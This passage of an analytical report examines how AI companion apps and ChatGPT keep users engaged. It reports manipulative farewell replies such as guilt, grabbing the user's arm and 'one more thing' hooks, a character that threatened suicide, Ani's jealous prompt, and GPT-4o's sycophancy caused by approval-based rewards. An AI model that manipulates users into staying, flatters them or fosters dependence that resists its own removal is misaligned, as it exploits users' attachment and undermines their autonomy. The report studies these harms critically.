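| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, which is the figure people usually quote. The manipulative replies used six tactics, and some replies used more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

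| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the character | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a new selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going", with a grab at the user's arm | 13% |
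| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

At least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps used a tactic other than premature exit. That tactic is set aside here because a human friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone.

Chai's characters resisted goodbyes less than half as often as Replika's, which is surprising because Chai's 2023 training signal should have taught them to resist. Chai has changed its methods since then, which may explain the difference. The training may also have taught characters to prolong conversations before users try to leave, for example by asking questions, and the audit would not have measured that.

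The choice of characters may explain some of the differences between apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will react worse to a goodbye than one written as a study partner, whatever model the company uses.

### What the replies did to use

In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion that the researchers built on GPT-4. Each participant then chose and sent one of three goodbye messages. Jessie replied with one of six fixed lines, assigned at random. One was a friendly goodbye, and the other five each used a different tactic from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. They earned 17 cents for each extra minute, but didn't know this until afterwards.

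| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics increased all three measures. The widely quoted increase of "up to 14×" applies only to the number of messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out tactic, in which Jessie said she wanted to say "one more thing". The baseline was very low because most people who got a friendly goodbye sent no more messages. The most effective line kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

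Unlike the friendly goodbye, the other lines also invited a response. The experiment had no condition in which Jessie made a harmless but open-ended remark, so some of the effect may come from people's ordinary habit of replying.

A second experiment, with 1,160 adults chosen to match the US population, compared the "one more thing" line with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The line worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so it doesn't require much of a relationship.

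### Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment

To test whether people stayed because they were having fun, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, with three questions each on enjoyment, curiosity, anger and guilt. They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of a tactic's effect on use each feeling accounted for.

Curiosity explained part of the extra time, messages and words after the "one more thing" line. Anger explained part of the extra messages and words after every tactic but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people quickly sending an objection and then leaving. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect.

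A mediation analysis can mislead here because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. The second experiment offers simpler evidence. After 15 minutes of chat, the "one more thing" line raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while average enjoyment was 57 with the line and 58 without it. However, the enjoyment ratings reflected how fun participants expected continuing to be, not how fun the extra minutes were.

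The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after one of the tactics. In 75%, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Everyone in the sample who got the "one more thing" line asked about it or otherwise showed interest, while a third of the people Jessie grabbed by the arm reacted badly ("Are you threatening me?"). About 43% overall were polite, and some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. A company that counts messages would record all these replies as engagement.

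### What it could cost the company

The last experiment measured the risks to the company. Another 1,137 adults read a short exchange on an invented app, in which a user said goodbye and the companion gave one of the six replies. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, and whether the company should be liable and deserved to be sued.

| Companion's reply | Intent to quit | Bad word of mouth | Liable | Deserves to be sued |
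|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |

Restraint and emotional neglect clearly worsened all four ratings. Pressure to respond raised only the intent to quit and negative word of mouth, and premature exit raised only liability. Appeals to the fear of missing out showed no statistically significant differences from the neutral goodbye, although participants rated them as more manipulative. The liability ratings are hard to interpret because participants rated the company above the midpoint even when its companion simply said goodbye.

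A company that wants long-term income has to weigh an extra minute of chat against the chance of losing a customer. Suppose a subscriber brings in $8 a month after commission and 10% of subscribers leave each month, so the average subscriber is worth $80. If needy replies to goodbyes raised monthly churn to 11%, that would fall to $72.73. In return, the company would get about an extra minute of chat per goodbye from someone who sees no ads. An app that earns its money from advertising has less to lose, because each user is worth little to it.

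The gain also shows up much sooner than the loss. A one-day A/B test of conversation length would favour the clingy version, and the cancellations would come weeks later. Even a company that tracked cancellations would have no clear reason to drop the "one more thing" line, which kept people longest and had no measurable penalty.

These ratings are a rough guide to what paying users would do, since participants judged a single line from a companion they had never used. Some users choose possessive characters, and Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, an anime type whose love is obsessive and sometimes violent.

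### Flourish and the limits of one app

De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish, a "wellness buddy" run by a public benefit corporation, as a contrast and predicted that it would not manipulate users. A public benefit corporation's charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. None of Flourish's 200 replies was manipulative, so its true rate of manipulation under these conditions is probably below 1.5%.

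It is hard to say why Flourish handles goodbyes differently from the other five apps, because it also has a different legal form and purpose, and at the time it had neither ads nor premium add-ons. Its closest match is Replika, which also offers a single supportive companion but resisted 31% of goodbyes. The two still differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of legal form or source of income. Researchers would need several companies of each kind, or one that changed its business model but kept the same companion character.

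### Levels, shops and purchase prompts

Companion apps also use menus, rewards and payment screens to keep users. Rauh and colleagues examined these features in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. A researcher followed a script on a freshly reset phone, signing up, using the free features, and then buying in-app currency and a subscription. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two people independently annotated the recordings of the later stages and then compared their annotations.

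The researchers looked mainly for dark patterns, designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, whether intentionally or not. Of the 276 they found, 87 involved missing, unclear or false information, and 100 involved how an app presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. The other 89 fitted neither group.

| App | Dark patterns | Humanlike features | Relationship levels | Shop |
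|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | Yes | Yes |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | Yes | No |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | No | Yes |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | No | No |

The individual designs are more informative than the totals, which are too similar to support a ranking. The totals also count trivial and serious flaws equally, and annotators have more to mark in an app with more screens.

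Three of the apps turn the relationship into a game. In Paradot, users earn "relationship points" that raise their level with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Linky, Paradot and Replika give out currency for the first visit of each day. Linky puts this reward on the subscription screen, so anyone who collects it sees the offer again. All five apps have their own currency, which makes real spending harder to track and can leave users with a small balance they have to come back to use.

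Apps often ask for money just when the user has become interested in something. Paradot told the researchers that it was forming memories of the conversation, but when the researchers clicked to see the memories, it showed an offer to upgrade. The annotators marked 15 dark patterns on subscription pages and another 20 in ads for subscriptions elsewhere in the apps. Four of the five apps did not clearly explain how to cancel.

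Replika ties its sales to the companion most closely. It has over 30 million downloads and about 542,000 monthly users, according to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). New users answer a long survey about their desires and mental health, then create one companion, which appears as an animated figure in a room they can furnish. A "diary" describes what the companion did and thought while the user was away. The figure stands in the background of the subscription screens and responds warmly when the user buys it something.

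Near the end of the test, the researchers told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character wrote "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Linky's and Replika's asked for a reason. HiWaifu's tried to make the user feel mildly guilty but then walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression. This was only one message per app, but it adds evidence about users ending the relationship rather than just a chat, and it covers three apps that the farewell audit did not.

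### Breaking up after months together

The participants in the farewell experiments were strangers to Jessie, so they had little reason to feel guilty about leaving. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had started a romance with an AI as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Six of the relationships had ended.

When one woman tried to leave a possessive boyfriend character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. She was too frightened to try another AI relationship. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app after her exams said the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later for a study, it told her it had missed her.

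A third woman said that during arguments, her AI boyfriend on an app called BIMOBIMO would block her, and she had to win him back. This used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such methods relationship-based deceptive patterns because they exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Interviews with 16 volunteers cannot show how common these methods are, and people with dramatic stories may have been more willing to take part. But the interviews cover months of attachment, which a 15-minute chat cannot reproduce.

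In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) explains why attachment could make leaving harder. People seek comfort from those they are attached to and feel driven to look after anyone who seems distressed. When a companion acts hurt, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who appears to need them. On this theory, pleas such as "I need you" should work better on attached users than on strangers, though nobody has tested this yet. If they do, the first experiment, in which such pleas increased use less than any other tactic, understated their effect on regular users.

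*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people on a Replika forum have described guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting a companion. The paper suggests the Tamagotchi virtual pet as a gentler model. Some versions grow up, find a partner and move out, so the owner's care has a happy ending.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no major platform had designed an ending for its companions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, recommends that conversations be allowed to end naturally and that the AI show no jealousy or distress when users leave.

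### Ani

Ani, an anime-style companion from Elon Musk's company xAI, combines a level system with jealousy. xAI released her in July 2025 in its Grok app for subscribers to SuperGrok, which cost $30 a month, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend*. Conger's *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, citing online guides, reported that users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams. Higher levels unlock more sexual content, including a lacy lingerie outfit.

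When an app charges a flat subscription, levels can increase its revenue by encouraging users to renew. Someone who has spent weeks reaching a high level has something to lose by cancelling, even if they no longer enjoy the conversations much.

A married man told Conger that he had asked Ani to avoid intimacy in future conversations. Ani swore at him and expressed jealousy, and he eventually deleted his chat history.

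In this case we know at least one cause, the characters' instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed the instructions behind several of its characters. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin verified in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that Ani's instructions were to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion's instructions called for a connection that leaves users "wanting more right now". Two people told the reporters that Musk had championed a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to the chatbot.

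### Where the behaviour comes from

For the other apps, nobody outside the companies knows why the characters try to stop users from leaving. A company may have trained them on engagement signals, as Chai and Meta did, or written the behaviour into a prompt, as xAI did. The underlying model may also have learned it from human text, since romance and fan fiction often feature lovers who beg their partners to stay or grab them by the wrist. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open and do not know whether the designers are aware of the behaviour.

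The results give some reason to doubt that companies carefully optimized these goodbyes, since a company that had tested them for profit would probably have chosen a different mix of tactics. Premature exit and emotional neglect were the two most common tactics in the audit, but they increased use the least in the experiment, and emotional neglect also did a lot of damage to the company's reputation. Appeals to the fear of missing out increased use the most and did the least damage, but they appeared in only 16% of manipulative replies.

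Several cases from the interviews are also evidence against deliberate design. A user had created the character who threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. Other participants were dating general-purpose assistants, including a man whose ChatGPT companion told him it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. Chen and Hiniker nevertheless describe companions as "designed to hold onto their users", which interviews and chat excerpts cannot establish.

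Models don't have to behave this way. In a sample dialogue from *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite respected the user's wish to leave throughout. This is one example, but together with Flourish's 200 replies it suggests that a company whose characters try to keep users from leaving could prevent this if it wanted to.

Clingy characters can also spread without anyone asking for them. If two versions of a character happen to respond differently to a goodbye, and a company keeps the one with longer sessions, it will tend to keep the one that clings. Its staff could truthfully say they never trained or prompted a character to cling. Whether that would protect the company depends on the law, and some new laws on companion chatbots restrict such tactics directly.

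## ChatGPT, user approval and attachment to GPT-4o

ChatGPT is a general assistant that OpenAI sells to consumers mainly by subscription, but many people treat it as a companion. Users were particularly fond of GPT-4o, its default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o much more flattering than OpenAI had intended, and the company explained publicly how its training had caused this. Four months later OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and users protested until it came back.

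### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their weights shape how the model behaves. The update that reached all users on 25 April added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information.

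OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and agreement at the expense of accuracy). The company has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how a modest change could have this effect. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan, and training compares two possible replies.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight |
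|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The main signal scores the honest reply higher in both cases. When the weight on thumbs ratings exceeds one third, the flattering reply gets the higher total score, so training makes flattering replies more likely.

The updated model complimented users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behaviour on too much focus on short-term feedback.

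OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal from the effects of the other changes. The explanation is still plausible, and Meta later kept such signals out of reinforcement learning for similar reasons.

Restoring the earlier version did not solve the whole problem, which had begun before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails in March, a month before the update. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's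 *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of its 500 million weekly users at the time would have had a crisis without it.

### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the results were generally good. The company also ran an A/B test with a small share of users, which it judged by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the new model. Some staff who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk.

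The company therefore had good numbers and a few uneasy experts, and it went with the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had just rewarded. When Meta tested version 12 of its characters, real users did not send more messages, which revealed a fault in the reward model. ChatGPT's users rated the flattering model well, so the test made the mistake look like an improvement. A short test of approval also cannot detect harm that takes weeks to appear, such as a user becoming surer of a delusion.

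OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to block releases over problems with personality, honesty or reliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. It kept using user feedback, but said it would change how it did so to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account explains how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, so outsiders cannot check whether the new target is much better than the old one.

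### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that protests began within hours and that one student told Altman GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

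In September, after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen. People who had paid to keep talking to GPT-4o could therefore be switched away from it in the conversations where they wanted it most.

OpenAI had reasons to want people to move on from GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study also found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated mental health crises, though it still did badly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as "roon", called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned"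 and wrote that he hoped it would die soon, in a post he later deleted. His remark was not company policy, but it shows how sharply some staff and some customers disagreed about the model.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Four days later, it also ended developers' access to the latest ChatGPT version of the model. As of August 2026, developers could still use a fixed version from November 2024, which lacks the later changes to the model's personality.

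### What the protests show about demand

The August protest kept GPT-4o available for six more months, which showed that attached users can change a company's decision, at least for a while. It is less clear how many people wanted this and exactly what they wanted.

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Both figures include the 6% that did both. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing in public may exaggerate their grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the model to a "friend of my heart", so the feeling was not limited to English speakers.

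The protest also continued for months. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with a language model. Users wanted to keep GPT-4o because of the relationships and habits they had built with it, and because they considered the replacements inadequate and the company's decisions unreasonable.

Some of the anger was about losing the choice. One user in Lai's sample wrote that being able to pick "who I talk to" was a basic right. Posts that described the change as forced on users were more likely to speak of rights and consent. This is only an association, but it suggests that a company could avoid some protest, without keeping a model forever, by giving notice and keeping the old model available for a while alongside the new one.

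Users may also have been wrong about what they had lost. Many described the later models as cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint with a clinical assessment of successive GPT models and, as its title indicates, does not attribute the difference to a loss of empathy. It also relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its removal. The model need not intend this. Any trait that makes people fond of a model also makes them likely to defend it, so the models that encourage the most dependence may be the hardest to withdraw.

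When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so this would be at most 800,000 people. If all of them had paid $20 a month and cancelled in protest, OpenAI would have lost about $190 million a year, or around 1% of its 2025 revenue, which *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts at $20 billion. But most users had no access to GPT-4o because they didn't pay, so the 0.1% figure understates the model's popularity among those who could use it.

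OpenAI could afford to lose these customers, but a company that sells only companions could not, because attached users may be most of its paying customers. The same protest would put much more of its income at risk, and it probably would not have another large business to make up the loss.

### Whether heavier use leaves people worse off

OpenAI's concern about reliance came partly from its own research. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. They also ran a month-long trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation topic. The researchers had expected the more humanlike voice to matter, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it made no difference. On average, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes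 were those who used ChatGPT the most.

This does not show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes. The researchers randomized the type of conversation, but participants largely chose how much to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone who becomes lonelier during the month may turn to ChatGPT more often, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers could test for a causal effect by paying a random half of heavy users to cut back, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media.

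The finding had little effect on the product at first. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, five months after publishing the results.

The same doubt about cause applies to the survey of Character.AI users by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, which linked using chatbots for companionship to lower well-being. In that study, 244 people also donated their chats, so the researchers could see what users talked about as well as what they reported. But the chats cannot show how those users would have felt without the service.

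*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) provides stronger causal evidence from randomized trials with 3,532 people. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and assigned people to different settings. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and created the most attachment. A month of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological and social health, though they still showed some signs of wanting to continue.

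In these trials, a setting that attracted people did not measurably benefit them. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this gap between use and benefit, which appeared here with a conversational AI. But a lack of benefit is not the same as harm, and a month may be too short for either to show. People who join a study may also differ from those who look for a companion because they are lonely.

In other experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation, and feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect. Wu also cites interviews with 18 Replika users who found their relationships with the chatbot rewarding.

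These results can all be true. A conversation, like a good film, may make someone feel better that evening without improving their life over a month. The experiments on relief measured people soon after the conversation, when the effect should be largest. The average effect over a month could also be zero because some isolated people benefit while other people withdraw from their friends.

The evidence supports OpenAI's decision to treat very heavy use as a warning sign, but not the claim that each extra hour does harm. It gives even less support to the idea that people who keep coming back must be better off.

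### Where OpenAI's money comes from

OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since GPT-4o's removal, and a larger share now comes from businesses. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion from July to September 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. Consumers and businesses each supplied about half, according to an interview with OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). Business revenue had doubled in a quarter while consumer revenue grew by 20%, which implies that consumers supplied more than 60% of revenue the quarter before.

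By October, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million paid. OpenAI began testing advertising in February 2026 on the free version and on Go, an $8 subscription. By late August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that by October more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system, which was available in 83 countries. Friar said in early December that the annual rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The higher rate may not last, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

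Even so, advertising remains a small part of the business. At the end of November OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, so advertising supplied 4% to 6% of it. The figures also allow a rough comparison of what different users are worth:

| | Calculation | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| A paying user | About $4.75 billion in three months from 90 to 100 million people | $16 to $18 |
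| A free user | $2 billion a year from 1.1 billion people | 15 cents |

The first row assumes that advertising made up about a quarter of a billion dollars of consumer revenue in that quarter and subscriptions the rest. The second row ignores the ads shown to Go subscribers and the absence of ads in some countries. Neither assumption affects the main result, that a paying user brings in roughly 100 times as much as a free one. On Talkie and Xingye the ratio was about ten. OpenAI therefore gains far more from turning a free user into a subscriber, or from keeping a subscriber, than from showing someone more ads. Restoring GPT-4o only for paying users fitted this incentive, because anyone who missed it had to subscribe to use it.

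The way OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT also weakens the link between income and hours of use. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for results such as purchases. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, after which advertisers compete in an auction. Ten minutes of choosing a sofa should therefore earn more than an evening of talking about a divorce. When OpenAI announced its ad tests, it also barred ads near sensitive topics such as mental health.

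Personal conversations could still have indirect value to advertisers. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system can use a person's wider ChatGPT history to choose ads, so someone who confides in it regularly becomes easier to target.

### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which appeared three days before GPT-4o's removal, says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that less time in the product often means the product worked. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says more categorically, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promises that ads will not influence answers and that OpenAI will put users' trust ahead of revenue.

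But OpenAI also says in the 2025 statement that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits also measure engagement, but they do not reward a model for dragging out a conversation. Someone who comes back every day because ChatGPT helps with their work counts the same as someone who comes back every day because they have nobody else to talk to. A character that people grow attached to would do very well on this measure even if it never tried to stop them from leaving.

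Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the week the ad tests began, doubts that the promises will hold. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but feared that later ones would not, because advertising would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules. She also pointed to reports that the company already optimized for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering, but she offered no direct evidence of this. The April 2025 update shows that approval signals can produce flattery, but OpenAI described this as a mistake, not a plan to increase use.

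In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported early results in which ads had not affected consumer trust and users seldom dismissed them. These measures show whether users tolerate the ads, but they cannot show whether advertising has changed what the company trains its models to do.

The financial pressure has grown since then. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's revenue barely changed between the end of September and the end of November 2026 and was about 20% below its internal target. But a spokesperson told her that advertising was "scaling rapidly". This gives OpenAI more reason to show more ads and bring people back more often, and its promise about time spent would not prevent either.

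## What each source of income predicts about how characters will be tuned

OpenAI can promise not to optimize ChatGPT for time spent because a longer conversation earns it little extra. An app that shows an ad every few minutes would give up much more by making the same promise. In the profit-per-user formula, an extra hour of use can bring in money through ads, gifts and purchases, or a higher chance of renewal, and it is profitable only if that income exceeds the inference cost. The largest source of extra income varies by type of company, and so does the character behaviour that is most profitable. But companies tune characters on signals that arrive within days, while the income often comes later.

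| Source of income | What adds profit at the margin | Signal available within days | Likely behaviour | How the cases fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Another ad seen or clicked, if it earns more than the conversation costs | Ads shown, session length, daily visits | Hooks and reluctant goodbyes, on a cheap model | Talkie fits; ChatGPT, where most advertisers pay for clicks or results, fits less well |
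| Flat subscription | Another renewal | First-week activity, cancellations | Good memory, warmth, daily check-ins, limits on heavy use | Chai's retention test fits; xAI's Ani does not |
| Gifts | Another moment that moves people to pay | Income minute by minute | Surprises, thanks by name, shared goals, pleas | Neuro-sama fits, except when its owner asked fans to stop |
| In-app purchases | Another sale, often to someone who has bought before | Sales within minutes of an offer | Locked scenes, relationship levels, offers at emotional moments | Paradot and Enjoy-AI Town fit |
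| Merchandise and licensing | Another product per fan, or another licensee | Advance orders, only when there is something to sell | A distinctive, stable and inoffensive personality | COVER and ANYCOLOR fit, but with human performers |
| Part of a larger platform | A user who stays with the platform or reveals something useful to advertisers | Days active and messages in a week-long test | Whatever raises the platform's own measure | Meta fits; OpenAI fits in part |

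De Freitas and colleagues' audit of goodbyes offers a rough check on the first two rows. Talkie, which earns most of its money from advertising, resisted 57% of goodbyes. Replika resisted 31%, and Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* describes Replika's business as more centred on subscriptions. The difference is in the predicted direction, but two apps are a very small sample. Ani doesn't fit the prediction. xAI sold her as part of a flat subscription, yet her instructions made her jealous. Executives can also choose a measure that doesn't match how the company earns its money, and Elon Musk reportedly championed one that counted seconds of use.

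Short tests also favor characters that keep users active. A subscription company wants renewals, but a test that lasts a day or a week mostly measures activity. Chai found only after thirty days that, of three training signals, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst for retention. Companies with quite different sources of income may end up with similar characters because they all run the same short tests.

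### Heavy use that loses money

Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, had the engagement that an advertising business is supposed to want. According to the chief executive's sworn declaration to the court, summarized in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, a total of 44 cents per monthly user.

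Computing cost $56.1 million from January to August, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That is $7 million a month, or about 58 cents per user if the number of users was steady. Even at August's level, advertising covered only 36% of the computing bill, and all revenue covered 76%. The bill probably includes some training. The ratios are also averages, so some users in countries with expensive ads may have been profitable, but a typical extra hour from a free user probably lost money. The company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

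An advertising company in this position can lower its cost for each hour of use or sell more ads in that hour. Character.AI did both. It moved to cheaper chips and to open-weight models that it trained further, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), and its advertising revenue grew fivefold in 13 months.

More ads can also annoy users. The rule that Zhang and colleagues derived for AI search and chat favours ads when users mind them less, and ad-free replies when new subscribers are worth more. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) finds that ads people find intrusive cause bad feeling and reduce engagement. This may be a particular problem for companions, because they depend on what users confide. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them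 less willing to use personalization.

### Selling progress in a relationship

In-app purchases can grow quickly, as in Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation game in which users take on new identities, explore a town and form relationships with AI characters. Users spend a currency called Coins on food, gifts and items made by other users, and this spending is linked to intimacy with the characters. They use a second currency, Hearts, to unlock story chapters and important interactions. A subscription makes the relationship level rise faster.

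The app took in $3.01 million in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, nearly five times as much as in the previous 30, according to 虎嗅网's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026). Downloads rose by only 74%, so revenue per download nearly tripled. The article also says that the characters muddle their memories, repeat themselves and act out of character. Users spent far more despite these faults, which suggests that selling progress can earn more than improving the conversation. However, the total includes subscriptions, and revenue may not stay this high.

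Purchases also tend to come from a few people. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore (2026) reports that the top tenth of spenders account for about half of the consumer AI spending she could observe on American cards. Those people mostly buy coding, productivity and creative tools, so the figure may not apply to companions. If it does, a company that tunes its characters to raise sales will tune them to suit a small and probably very attached minority.

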